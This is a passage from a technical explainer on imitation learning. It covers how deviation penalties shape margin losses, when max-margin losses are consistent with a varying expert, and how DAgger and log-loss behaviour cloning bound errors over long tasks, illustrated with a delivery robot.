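| Smoothed, plus 10 per road cell | 4.4 | 40.9 | 20 |

The count and the smoothed field both rank the detour into the road as the mildest deviation, because it is short and close to the expert's path. A designer who knows the road is dangerous can correct this by hand. Ratliff and colleagues recommended marking state-action pairs known to be poor, which forces a large margin against them. The separate collision margin in some self-driving planners works the same way.

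Loss-augmented planning lowers the cost of the marked cells during training, so the planner routes through them and the updates raise the cost assigned to their features. If road and pavement have identical features, no weights can give them different costs.

The same paper suggests constraining the weights directly, for example by requiring one kind of ground to have at least twice the cost of another. This constraint holds on every map, including those without demonstrations, but the designer has to know a sensible ratio. Penalising the policy for breaking a safety rule, regardless of what the expert did, requires a separate term in the objective.

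### Calculating the cost of a deviation

If the cost of each outcome is known, the designer can calculate the penalty instead of guessing it. This is common in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best of a huge number of combinations, such as delivery routes or staff rosters. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, describe the regret loss:

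regret = C(x, a, ξ) − C(x, a*, ξ)

Here C is the cost, x is the situation, a is the learner's decision, a* is the expert's, and ξ is whatever was uncertain at the time, such as how many patients would arrive. If the learner's delivery plan takes 94 minutes and the expert's takes 90, the regret is 4 minutes, even if the two plans look very different.

Gawas and colleagues write that regret is never negative and is zero only when the two decisions coincide, which is true only if the expert's decision was the single best one for what actually happened. An expert who could not foresee ξ may do worse than the learner, which makes the regret negative. An expert who works out a* in hindsight avoids this, but the learner then has to imitate decisions based on information it will never have. In the paper's experiments on assigning patients to physicians, policies trained on an expert that planned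 under uncertainty consistently outperformed those trained on one that knew the future.

Regret suits models that predict unknown quantities, such as travel times, and pass them to a solver that makes the plan. If the predictions also enter the constraints, the plan may be impossible to carry out, so the loss needs an extra penalty for that. Regret is also hard to minimise by gradient descent, because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the plan unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another. One remedy is to minimise a convex substitute called SPO+. Producing expert decisions also takes a lot of computation, since each one requires solving an optimisation problem. Gawas and colleagues found that letting the solver stop within 2% of the optimum gave similar results with about half the computation.

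When decisions come in sequence, the cost of an action includes everything that follows from it. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, built this into a method called SEARN, for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence one after another. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = L(s, a) − min over a′ of L(s, a′)

where L(s, a) is the expected loss of the finished answer if the program takes action a and the current policy makes all the remaining decisions. To measure it, the program tries every action in turn and lets the policy finish each time. For a handwritten word of eight letters, with 26 options for each, that means 208 completions in every round of training. The first policy looks up the correct answers, which exist only for the training data. Each round trains a classifier on the measured penalties and mixes it into the policy,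 until the policy no longer depends on the answers.

SEARN needs a known loss for every finished answer and a good starting policy. In return, the penalty no longer has to split up step by step, as it does in loss-augmented planning. Daumé and colleagues proved that in some problems the best next action takes constant time to find while the loss-augmented search is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it. They also proved that the final policy's loss exceeds the starting policy's by at most

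2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T

where T is the largest number of steps, ℓ is the average penalty that the trained classifiers incur, and c is the expected loss of the worst possible answer. The proof assumes 2T³ ln T rounds, which is more than 2,000 for an eight-letter word. In practice, they tuned the mixing rate and the number of rounds on held-out data.

Finishing a word 208 times is cheap, but letting a half-trained policy finish a drive is not. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, therefore hand control to the expert. In their method, AggreVaTe, the current policy drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries one action. The expert then takes over until the end of the run, and the program records the cost from that action onwards. Over many runs, the program learns to estimate Q*(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a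 and leaving the rest to the expert. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − min over a′ of Q*(s, a′)

A deviation has a small penalty if the expert could soon recover from it. The action that leads to the lowest task loss has no penalty, and it is not always the action the expert would have taken.

Ross and Bagnell use the example of a car near a cliff to explain the benefit of weighting deviations by their future cost. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, asks the expert to label the states that the learner reaches, but it treats all disagreements equally. If the car drives straight off the cliff, the expert's advice afterwards is to go straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that only counts disagreements may therefore learn to drive off. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate of the future cost may prevent this. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation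 Learning* (2018) treats DAgger as the special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The expert's future cost is then zero, so the penalty is just the immediate distance.

With enough rounds and data, the total cost of AggreVaTe's policy exceeds the expert's by at most Tε, where T is the horizon and ε is the average penalty of the best available policy over the states the learner visited during training. *Convergence of Value Aggregation* measures ε relative to the expert's actions instead of the lowest-cost ones, so ε can be negative, in which case the learner can do better than the expert.

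AggreVaTe gets only one estimate, for one action, from a whole run. With DAgger, the expert can label every state along the way, so a run of 3,000 steps can yield 3,000 labels. Ross and Bagnell suggest training by plain imitation first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

The expert's future cost can also underestimate the learner's. Suppose a short route follows a narrow road between two cliffs, and a longer route is safe. An expert who drives the narrow road well has a low future cost there, so the learner heads for it and eventually falls off, even though it could have managed the longer route. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) reduces this problem by having the expert finish each run with probability β and the learner finish it otherwise, so the estimates partly reflect the learner's ability. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) still uses the general approach,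 training a policy for visual games by comparing the score gains that follow different moves from the same state.

### Scale and oversized penalties

Multiplying every penalty by ten changes little if the scores can grow freely, because the scores can also grow tenfold and leave the policy's choices the same. A regulariser discourages this growth, since larger scores need larger weights. If the penalties and weights are both multiplied by k, the loss is multiplied by k but the regulariser is multiplied by k². For scores that are weighted sums of features, multiplying the penalties by k therefore affects the policy's choices exactly as multiplying the regularisation strength λ by k would, and dividing λ by k cancels the effect.

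In an example with one demonstration, the expert's lead equals a single weight w, and λ is 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the best weight is 1 and the loss is zero. With a penalty of 10, the best weight is only 2, because a larger weight would add more to the regulariser than it would remove from the loss, so a loss of 8 remains. When there are many demonstrations, oversized penalties keep the easy ones from ever reaching their margins, so they continue to compete with the hard ones in determining the weights.

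Anything else that limits the scores has a similar effect. In the footstep experiments of Ratliff and colleagues, an earlier cost function without exponentials generalised well only if the penalties stayed between 0 and 1. The exponential version could produce a much wider range of costs and worked with plain squared distance as the penalty.

One very large penalty can also keep other mistakes from being corrected. Suppose the policy at the junction scores slowing down at 5, stopping at 5.5 and speeding up at 0, with penalties of 1 for stopping and 20 for speeding up. The policy stops when it should slow down. Stopping violates its margin by 1.5 and speeding up violates its margin by 15, so the loss, which counts only the largest violation, is 15. Lowering the score for stopping to 3 would correct the policy's choice but leave the loss at 15, so minimising the loss does not directly lower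 that score. Updates that raise the score for slowing down may still fix the mistake, but only as a side effect of reducing the violation for speeding up, and the regulariser limits how far they go.

Tsochantaridis and colleagues had already noticed that an alternative with a large penalty can dominate the loss even when the policy would never confuse it with the right answer. They offered a second formula, slack rescaling, which demands the same margin of 1 everywhere and multiplies any shortfall by the penalty:

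max over a ≠ a* of Δ(a) × max(0, 1 + f(a) − f(a*))

Speeding up already trails by 5, so it adds nothing to the loss. The loss is 1 × 1.5, all from stopping, so the next update corrects stopping, as it should. The overall scale of the penalties also matters less here, since adjusting one constant restores the same weights. The drawback is harder computation, because the penalty now multiplies the score instead of being added to it, and an ordinary planner can no longer find the worst path by subtracting penalties from cell costs.

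Sarawagi and Gupta (2008), in *Accurate Max-Margin Training for Structured Output Spaces*, compared the two formulas on text. They included their own method, PosLearn, which gives each position in the answer its own slack variable so a violation at one position cannot hide an error at another. The table shows the percentage of words each method mislabelled.

| Task | Structured margin | Slack rescaling | PosLearn |
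|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in citations | 12.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Fields in postal addresses | 17.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| Names in English text | 2.89 | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| Grammatical links in Danish | 12.4 | not tested | 12.5 |

The structured margin performs clearly worse on the first two tasks and about the same on the others. Sarawagi and Gupta explain that it performs worse when features link more parts of the answer than the penalty does. In the Danish task, the features and the penalty both apply to single words. Path planning with features and penalties on single cells looks more like the Danish task, which suggests that crowding out may do less harm in planning, but they did not test this.

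### Hand-set penalties and undemonstrated states

The strongest reason to set penalties by hand is that careful experts avoid the worst actions. If no driver in the log ever sped up at a junction, the log contains no evidence of how bad that would be, but a designer knows. AggreVaTe learns an action's cost by trying it, which is unacceptable for actions such as driving towards a cliff, so the cost of those actions has to be estimated from a simulator or the expert's judgement. Measuring costs also still requires someone to choose the cost function.

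Designers may forget a hazard, exaggerate one, or choose a smoothing width so large that the road counts as a near miss. The engineers who built Crusher's cost maps by hand spent days on each site, yet on one course their map led the robot over a patch of ground more than twice as costly as the worst it met with no map, even though the total cost of the drive fell. A wrong penalty usually does less damage than a wrong cost, because costs determine the route directly, whereas with penalties the expert's choice remains the target. If the policy can meet every margin, it makes the expert's choice in every demonstrated state, however badly the designer ranked the alternatives. The ranking matters most when the policy cannot meet every margin, because training then favours the demonstrations with large penalties over the rest. This is a reason to give the highest penalties only to real hazards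 and to keep them within the range that the scores can reach. How much safety such penalties add is unknown. Ratliff and colleagues call marking bad choices a powerful method, but they did not compare training with and without it.

A penalty ranks the possible actions only in the states where training applies it. The penalty of 4 for speeding up at a junction does not directly affect what the policy does on a flooded road that no demonstration includes. The policy's behaviour there depends on how its scores generalise from other states. Penalties on whole paths also cover cells that the expert never entered, but only on the training maps. SEARN and AggreVaTe extend the coverage to states that the learner reached during its own training runs. If the flooded road appears in none of the demonstrations, training maps or training runs, no penalty for actions there enters the loss.

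## Checking a margin loss when the expert's choices vary

An operator who passes some bicycles on the left and others on the right gives the policy conflicting targets for what looks like the same state. Minimising the structured-margin loss still gives the best available policy when there are two actions with equal penalties, but it may not when there are three or more actions, even with unlimited data. This is possible even though the loss remains an upper bound on the penalty of whatever the policy chooses.

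The property to check is consistency. Let Δ(a, b) be the penalty for choosing action a when the expert chose b. If the expert picks each action in a state with a fixed probability, the best action there is the one with the lowest expected penalty. A loss is consistent with Δ if minimising its expected value always gives the best action the highest score, assuming unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to give the actions in each state any scores.

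### Three actions and no majority

Suppose the operator passes left with probability 0.40, passes right with probability 0.35 and stops with probability 0.25, and that every disagreement has a penalty of 1. Passing left is best, with an expected penalty of 0.60 against 0.65 and 0.75. Start with three equal scores and raise the score of left by t, up to 1. The loss is 1 − t when the operator passes left. It is 1 + t when the operator does anything else, because left is then the worst violator. The expected loss is

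0.40(1 − t) + 0.60(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t

Favouring any one action, even the best, or any two together increases the loss. The minimum is therefore a three-way tie, and tiny errors in the scores determine what the robot does. If the operator instead passes left with probability 0.60, the expected loss is 0.60(1 − t) + 0.40(1 + t) = 1 − 0.2t, where t is left's lead over the other two actions. The loss falls until t reaches 1, so the robot passes left.

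The upper bound holds in both cases. With the first set of probabilities, the tie has a loss of 1 and an expected penalty of up to 0.75, while a lead of 1 for left has a loss of 1.2 and an expected penalty of 0.60. The tie therefore has the lower bound, even though its expected penalty may be higher. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) call it misleading to infer from the bound that minimising the loss minimises the penalty, because the bound is usually far from tight.

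*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) showed that the uniform-margin loss of Crammer and Singer is consistent only if, in every state, some action has a probability above one half, which is called the dominant-label condition. With two actions, this condition can fail only at an exact tie, where either choice is equally good. Glasmachers published a proof that Crammer and Singer's method was consistent after all, but withdrew the claim in January 2011 because one step was wrong.

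Tewari and Bartlett (2007) pointed out in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* that the same tie is optimal when the expert splits evenly between left and right, between left and stop, or between right and stop. No single action is a best choice in all three cases, so no rule for choosing an action from the scores can recover the best one from the tie. They also showed that smoothing the hinge's corner doesn't fix this if the loss still penalises only the worst rival. Summing smooth penalties over all the rivals can fix it, but a sum over every possible path is much harder to compute than finding the worst one.

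The tie still carries some information, because it is optimal whenever no action has a majority. Those are the states where a robot should ask for help instead of choosing, if the loss for asking is half the loss for a mistake. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another hinge-type loss, which is inconsistent for the original task but consistent when the policy may abstain on parts of its answer.

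### Which penalties pass

Grading the penalties can remove the need for a majority. Suppose Δ is a distance, so it is the same in both directions and going through a third action is never shorter. For any action a, we can score each action b as −Δ(a, b), so that a scores highest and other actions score lower the further they are from it. The expected margin loss of these scores is exactly twice the expected penalty of a. If no other kind of scores could give a lower loss, the scores with the lowest expected loss would always favour the action with the lowest expected penalty. In the bicycle example, the scores that favour left have a loss of 1.2, twice 0.60, but the tie has a lower loss.

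Nowak-Vila and colleagues derived the minimum expected loss. It equals the average penalty between two expert actions, each drawn with the usual probabilities but linked so that they are as far apart as possible on average. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the draws can be linked so that they never match, and the minimum is 1. With a favourite at 0.60, both draws must be the favourite at least 20% of the time, and the minimum is 0.8. This is exactly twice the favourite's expected penalty of 0.40, so the expected loss cannot be lower than twice that penalty. The same reasoning applies to any distance when one action has at least half the probability.

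The actions are now speeds, and the penalty is the number of steps between them. The operator stops with probability 0.40, crawls with probability 0.25 and drives at full speed with probability 0.35.

| Scores favour | Expected penalty of that action | Expected margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Crawl | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Full speed | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| None (three-way tie) | depends on the tie-break | 1.75 |

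The margin loss finds the best action, crawling, even though no action has a majority and crawling is the operator's rarest choice. Crawling is the median, so at most half of the operator's choices lie on each side of it. The two draws can therefore be linked so that they always fall on opposite sides of crawling or on it, and the path between them passes through crawling. The argument extends to actions arranged in a tree, with distance measured along the branches. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved that the margin loss is consistent for every tree distance.

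They also proved a condition that any symmetric penalty must meet when there are more than two actions. It must be a distance, and for every three actions a, b and c there must be an action z, possibly one of the three, with

Δ(a, b) = Δ(a, z) + Δ(z, b)

and the same for the other two pairs. On a line, z is the middle action. On a tree, it is the junction where the three routes meet. With a uniform penalty there is no such z, because every direct distance is 1 and every detour is 2. The proof looks at the probabilities where the best choice changes. The margin loss has corners only at certainty or at an even split between two actions, whatever the penalty. A uniform penalty on three actions also has a corner at one third each, which the loss cannot reproduce. Nobody had shown whether the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

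Many common penalties fail. Counting wrong letters in a word fails because each letter has 26 options, and counting misplaced stops in a delivery order also fails. Counting unvisited cells on a map gives every mismatch the same penalty if an operator divides her trips among three equally long streets that share no cells, which leads to the bicycle problem again.

Squared distance fails even with a clear majority, because it violates the triangle inequality. Going from stop to full speed has a penalty of 4, but the penalties for going from stop to crawl and from crawl to full speed add up to only 2. If the operator stops 70% of the time and drives at full speed otherwise, crawling has the lowest expected squared penalty, at 1.0 against 1.2 for stopping, but the margin loss is lowest when stop scores highest. Whether crawling is a sensible compromise depends on the task. Under the squared penalty,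 the best choice switches from stopping to crawling once the probability of full speed passes one quarter, but the margin loss continues to favour stopping until that probability reaches one half.

Hazard penalties are worse still, because they are lopsided. Suppose driving on when the operator would stop has a penalty of 10, and stopping when the operator would drive on has a penalty of 1. If the operator stops 20% of the time, driving on has an expected penalty of 2 and stopping 0.8, so the robot should stop. But if d is the lead of stop over driving on, the expected margin loss is

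0.2 × max(0, 10 − d) + 0.8 × max(0, 1 + d)

which is lowest at d = −1, so the robot drives on. The penalties only move the points where each term reaches zero. Between those points the slope depends on the probabilities alone, so with two actions the more common one wins however large the hazard penalty is. Slack rescaling, which multiplies the shortfall by the penalty, gets this case right. With three actions and a uniform penalty of 1 it is identical to the structured margin and fails in the same way.

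### Restricted-max-margin and max-min-margin

One can also write the margin loss as a maximum over mixtures of actions, where r(b) is the share of action b in the mixture:

max over r of [Σ r(b)Δ(a*, b) + Σ r(b)f(b)] − f(a*)

This changes nothing, because the worst mixture can always be a single action, but it shows where to intervene. Nowak-Vila and colleagues proposed the restricted-max-margin loss, which keeps the formula but allows only mixtures for which a* would itself be a best choice. The max-min-margin loss, which several groups had studied earlier, allows every mixture but replaces the penalty against a* with the penalty of the best response to the mixture:

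max over r of [min over c of Σ r(b)Δ(c, b) + Σ r(b)f(b)] − f(a*)

For the operator with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the restricted loss and the max-min loss both have an expected value of 0.67 when the scores are tied and 0.60 when left leads by 1, so minimising either one selects left. The restricted loss is consistent wherever the ordinary margin loss is, and also for uniform penalties, but not for squared distance. The max-min loss is consistent for every penalty.

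These losses are harder to compute than the ordinary loss, which needs one search for the worst path. For the restricted loss, Nowak-Vila and colleagues left open whether an efficient search exists for any structured problem. The max-min loss requires solving a small two-sided optimisation in each training step. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, did this by adjusting r and the response alternately. For a sequence of M parts with R options each, every adjustment takes time proportional to MR², the same as one search for the worst sequence. They used 20 rounds per step in most experiments, but for sequences they used ten times the sequence length. They kept the number of rounds low by starting each solution from the last one for the same example.

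The gains were modest. On the largest of seven classification tasks, with 26 classes, the error was 14.6% with the margin loss, 13.5% with max-min and 13.2% with log loss. Log loss had the lowest error on four of the seven tasks. On handwritten words, all three were within 0.1 points of each other, even though counting wrong letters fails the consistency condition. An inconsistent loss therefore does not always raise the error much. It may have made little difference here because most handwritten letters are easy to tell apart.

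### Log loss, with the penalty added later

Minimising expected log loss gives the expert's own probabilities, here 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These contain nothing about harm, so the penalty has to come in when the robot acts. It should choose the action a that minimises

Σ π(b | s)Δ(a, b), summed over the actions b the expert might take

Suppose that when the operator would have acted differently, the penalty is 3 for passing right and 0.5 for stopping. The penalty for passing left is 1 if the operator would have passed right and 2 if the operator would have stopped. The expected penalties are 0.85 for passing left, 1.95 for passing right and 0.375 for stopping, so the robot stops, even though passing left is the operator's most probable action. The designer can later change a penalty without retraining.

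For whole paths, the sum would run over every route. But if the penalty counts cells the expert would not have visited, the robot needs only the probability that the expert enters each cell. It can give each cell a penalty of one minus that probability and run an ordinary planner.

All this relies on accurate probabilities. If an overconfident policy gave left 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, passing left would have an expected penalty of 0.15 and stopping 0.475, so the robot would pass. Log loss also has a weaker guarantee than the two-class hinge loss. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, explain that its bound on excess error shrinks with the square root of the excess log loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess log loss to a quarter. With the hinge loss, the bound shrinks in proportion to the excess loss. Their loss is a straight line near the decision boundary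 with a smooth tail, which gives it the proportional guarantee and a gradient everywhere. They extended it to structured answers, and on sequence tagging with a large vocabulary, training with it was 23 times faster than with a structured-margin loss.

### Experts who rarely vary

One defence of the margin loss is that a competent expert usually does the same thing in the same state, so the dominant-label condition holds. Long and Servedio (2013) support this defence in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, where they prove that minimising the uniform-margin loss brings the error to zero if the right label is always certain and the model can represent the rule behind it. This is because scaling up correct scores pushes the loss towards zero, and the loss bounds the error. The result covers linear scores and deep networks.

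A consistent loss can do worse than a margin loss under the same conditions, because consistency assumes a policy that can represent any scores. Long and Servedio generated ten classes from a linear rule and trained linear models on 10,000 examples. Accuracy was 94.4% with the margin loss and 87.5% with a consistent logistic loss. That logistic loss scores each class separately, so the result is not evidence against ordinary log loss, whose softmax normalises the scores across classes.

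The reply is convincing for single actions but much less convincing for whole paths. An expert who takes the favourite action 95% of the time at each of 20 steps follows the favourite path only 36% of the time. A smoothed or graded penalty reduces the problem, since most of the other paths will be close to the favourite, but the guarantee no longer applies.

If experts vary, the designer can also clean the data before training. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, collect several labels for each input and train on the one with the lowest total penalty against the rest, which is a majority vote when the penalties are equal. They proved that as the number of labels grows, this makes a wide class of otherwise inconsistent losses consistent. It would also correct the hazard example, since the vote would be "stop". But voting needs many labels when the leading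 choices are almost equally likely. If left has probability 0.40 and the other two actions have 0.35 and 0.25, a vote of three operators picks left only 42% of the time, and a vote of a hundred about 70%. Pooling the labels of similar recorded states requires fewer new labels, provided the states really are similar.

### Estimating how often the majority is missing

Before training with a margin loss, a practitioner can measure in what share of states the most common expert action has a probability below one half. The direct way is to draw a few hundred states at random from the log, show each one to many operators (or to the same operator on different days), and count the states in which no action gets more than half the votes. Overall agreement can't replace this count, because operators who agree 90% of the time on average may still split three ways at every junction.

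Small panels make experts look more consistent than they are. If the true probabilities of three actions are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no action has a majority, yet at least two of three operators will choose the same action 79% of the time. More than half will choose the same action 28% of the time with ten operators and 18% with twenty.

An easier way to estimate how often the expert has no majority action is to train a policy with log loss and count the held-out states where its highest probability is below one half. The probabilities should be checked first. Among held-out states where the policy gives its top action about 45%, the expert should take that action about 45% of the time. A low top probability can also mean that the operator saw something missing from the state, such as a cyclist walking back to the bicycle. Adding that information to the state may restore the majority. The count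 should be broken down by penalty, because a split over which side of an empty pavement to use matters far less than a split over whether to stop at a junction. If the high-penalty states lack a majority action, the simplest replacement for the margin loss is log loss, with the penalty applied when the policy chooses an action.

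## Choosing a loss for long tasks with discrete actions

Consistency concerns the best action in a single state. Errors can compound over a long task, so a low loss per step does not guarantee a good run. How much the delivery robot's training loss guarantees about a whole trip depends on whether the robot can recover from mistakes and on which loss the designer chose.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε per step, measured on the states the expert visits, and every step costs between 0 and 1. Write εₜ for the error rate at step t, so that the rates for all H steps add up to Hε. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the training loss gives no information about the policy's behaviour. In the worst case, every remaining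 step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. At most H steps remain, so the extra cost of the run is at most

H × (the sum of all the εₜ) = H × Hε = H²ε

Ross and Bagnell published this bound in 2010. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. With H = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, the cost of the worst possible run, so it sets no useful limit.

Some tasks reach the bound. Suppose the robot must choose between two streets at its first step and can't return from the wrong one. If the policy makes all its errors there, a 10% chance of a wrong turn is an average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps. A wrong turn adds a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is 10. With 1,000 steps, a policy with the same average error rate could take the wrong street every time.

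Errors spread evenly over the run do less damage. If any mistake is still final, an error rate of 0.001 gives an expected cost of 4.9 over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000, so a task ten times as long has 75 times the expected cost. The total can grow this way even when mistakes are not final. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. With two possible outputs, one error can reverse all later outputs until a second error switches them back. At the same error rate, the formula for this example gives 4.7 wrong outputs in 100 and 284 in 1,000.

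### DAgger and recoverability

DAgger changes which states the training data contains. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the program fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs. In each later round, the latest policy runs, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the policy reached. The program adds these pairs to the earlier ones and fits the next policy to all of them. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Early policies often reach states that better ones never do, so the expert can take some of the actions in the first rounds, with the expert's share shrinking towards zero.

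If the delivery robot puts a wheel on the grass, the operator's label says to steer back onto the pavement, and the next policy trains on that correction. How much this helps depends on recoverability, which is the cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest such cost over all the states the policy reaches. If the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on its own states, its extra cost is at most

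uHε

To prove this, Ross and colleagues replace the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step, until the expert performs the whole run. Each replacement changes the cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and then by at most u.

With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and a recovery cost of 5, the bound is 5 instead of 1,000. But if the agent can't get back from the wrong street, u is close to 1,000 and the bound is again too loose to be useful. The values of ε in the two bounds also come from different states. A policy may find it harder to match the expert on grass than on pavement, so its error rate under DAgger may be higher. The number of training rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uH, and each round requires running an imperfect policy.

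Both proofs work with any loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, including the hinge loss with a margin of 1, so they give no reason to prefer one such loss to another.

### Log loss on whole runs

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra obtained a better bound for behaviour cloning without further help from the expert. They used log loss and analysed whole runs instead of single steps.

The idea is easiest to see when the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner chooses from a finite set of equally predictable policies. Write |Π| for the number of policies in this set, which includes the expert's. Consider a policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations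 departs from the expert in at most

ln(|Π|/δ)/n

of runs. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, each of these runs loses at most R. The average shortfall in reward is therefore at most R ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and the horizon matters only if it affects R or |Π|.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. A policy that errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states makes a mistake in between ε and Hε of the expert's runs. The classical argument starts from ε and assumes the worst case, Hε, while the newer one bounds the fraction of runs directly. In the 1,000-step task, the policy that always takes the wrong street has an average error of only 0.001, but the first demonstration rules it out.

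Log loss extends this reasoning to policies and experts that act at random. Adding up the log loss over a run gives minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the expert's actions. The probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for every policy, so they don't affect the comparison. The policy with the lowest total log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs most likely, and statisticians already had guarantees for such a choice. They state them in terms of the Hellinger distance D between two distributions, here the distributions P and Q of the expert's and the policy's runs:

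D² = the sum, over all possible runs, of (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common. If the expert always produces the same run and the policy reproduces it with probability 0.99, D² is about 0.01.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the guarantee that Foster, Block and Misra used. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the lowest log loss has

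D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.0034, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in reward is then at most a constant times R × D². For a stochastic expert, the bound is a constant times R × D, which is weaker because D is much larger than D² when D is small.

Indicator (0-1), squared, absolute and hinge losses do not share this guarantee, because their sums over a run are not the logarithm of the run's probability. If the expert is deterministic and training fits every recorded action perfectly, the counting argument applies to them too, and the difference disappears. The difference matters when the expert's choices vary. Suppose the operator passes 60% of bicycles on the left and 40% on the right. Minimising the indicator loss, the hinge loss or the absolute loss (one minus the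 probability of the expert's action) gives a policy that always passes left. In a run with twenty bicycles, the operator passes all of them on the left fewer than one time in 25,000, so this policy never produces most of the operator's runs.

Squared loss on the probabilities recovers the 60% and 40%, but rare actions have little effect on it. If the operator brakes hard with probability 0.001 at each step, a policy that never brakes hard has an excess squared error of only one millionth per step, yet 63% of the operator's 1,000-step runs include hard braking. The log loss of that policy is infinite if the data contain even one hard brake.

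The table shows how the shortfall in reward grows, omitting constants and δ. In the third row, |Π₁| is the number of candidate policies for a single step.

| Training and assumptions | Total reward at most 1 | Reward of up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator loss, classical analysis, deterministic expert | H ln\|Π\|/n | H² ln\|Π\|/n |
| Log loss, deterministic expert, same policy at every step | ln\|Π\|/n | H ln\|Π\|/n |
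| Log loss, deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | H ln\|Π₁\|/n | H² ln\|Π₁\|/n |
| Log loss, varying expert, same policy at every step | √(ln\|Π\|/n) | H√(ln\|Π\|/n) |

The third row shows why the steps need to share parameters. If each step has its own policy, there are |Π₁|^H combinations, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to H. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step avoids this growth. The other assumption, that the policy class contains the expert, is harder to check.

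Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game with discrete actions. The shortfall did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer runs supply more labelled states. Neither environment showed the quadratic growth that the classical bound allows, though two environments are a small sample.

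### Paying for single labels

Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, in general, no interactive method, including DAgger, needs fewer labelled runs than cloning with log loss. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reach a conclusion more favourable to DAgger by counting labelled states instead of runs.

STAGGER runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert what to do there and immediately updates the policy with log loss. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π, the shortfall after N labels is at most about uH ln|Π|/N. With N labels, behaviour cloning gets N/H complete runs, and its bound is about RH ln|Π|/N, which is larger by a factor of R/u.

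An expert's answer to a question usually costs more than a pair from an ordinary demonstration, because the expert has to judge a state that someone else created. With a total reward R of up to 1,000 and a recovery cost u of 5, R/u is up to 200, so STAGGER keeps the better guarantee as long as an answer costs well under 200 times as much as a demonstration pair. If a mistake can lose the whole reward, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears.

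Li and Zhang tested four simulated robots with continuous actions and runs of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller for the Ant and Hopper robots. They also tried starting from demonstrations and then asking the expert for labels. Their guarantee for this combination is not much worse than for either source alone, and in some environments the combination outperformed both for the same total labelling effort.

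### Experts who make mistakes

The varying expert in the table behaves in varied ways that are worth copying. Halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations for this expert and twice as many for a deterministic one. The problem changes if some of the variation is mistakes that the learner should not copy.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a noisy expert as a good expert who takes a random action instead with probability η at each step. They want the learner to match the good expert, not the noisy one. With η = 0.05, only about one 100-step run in 170 has no random actions. In the worst case, any random action takes the run off the good expert's path permanently, so the demonstrations hardly ever show the later part of that path. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon,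 even if the designer knows η and the distribution of random actions. Sriraman and colleagues proved that no other method that uses only demonstrations can avoid this.

Asking the expert about states on the learner's own runs avoids the exponential growth. The learner can reach the later states itself, and the noisy expert still gives the right answer there most of the time. The number of rounds then grows at most with the square of the horizon. If the designer does not know how the expert slips, Sriraman and colleagues also need the good expert to be deterministic and its action to stay more probable than any particular slip.

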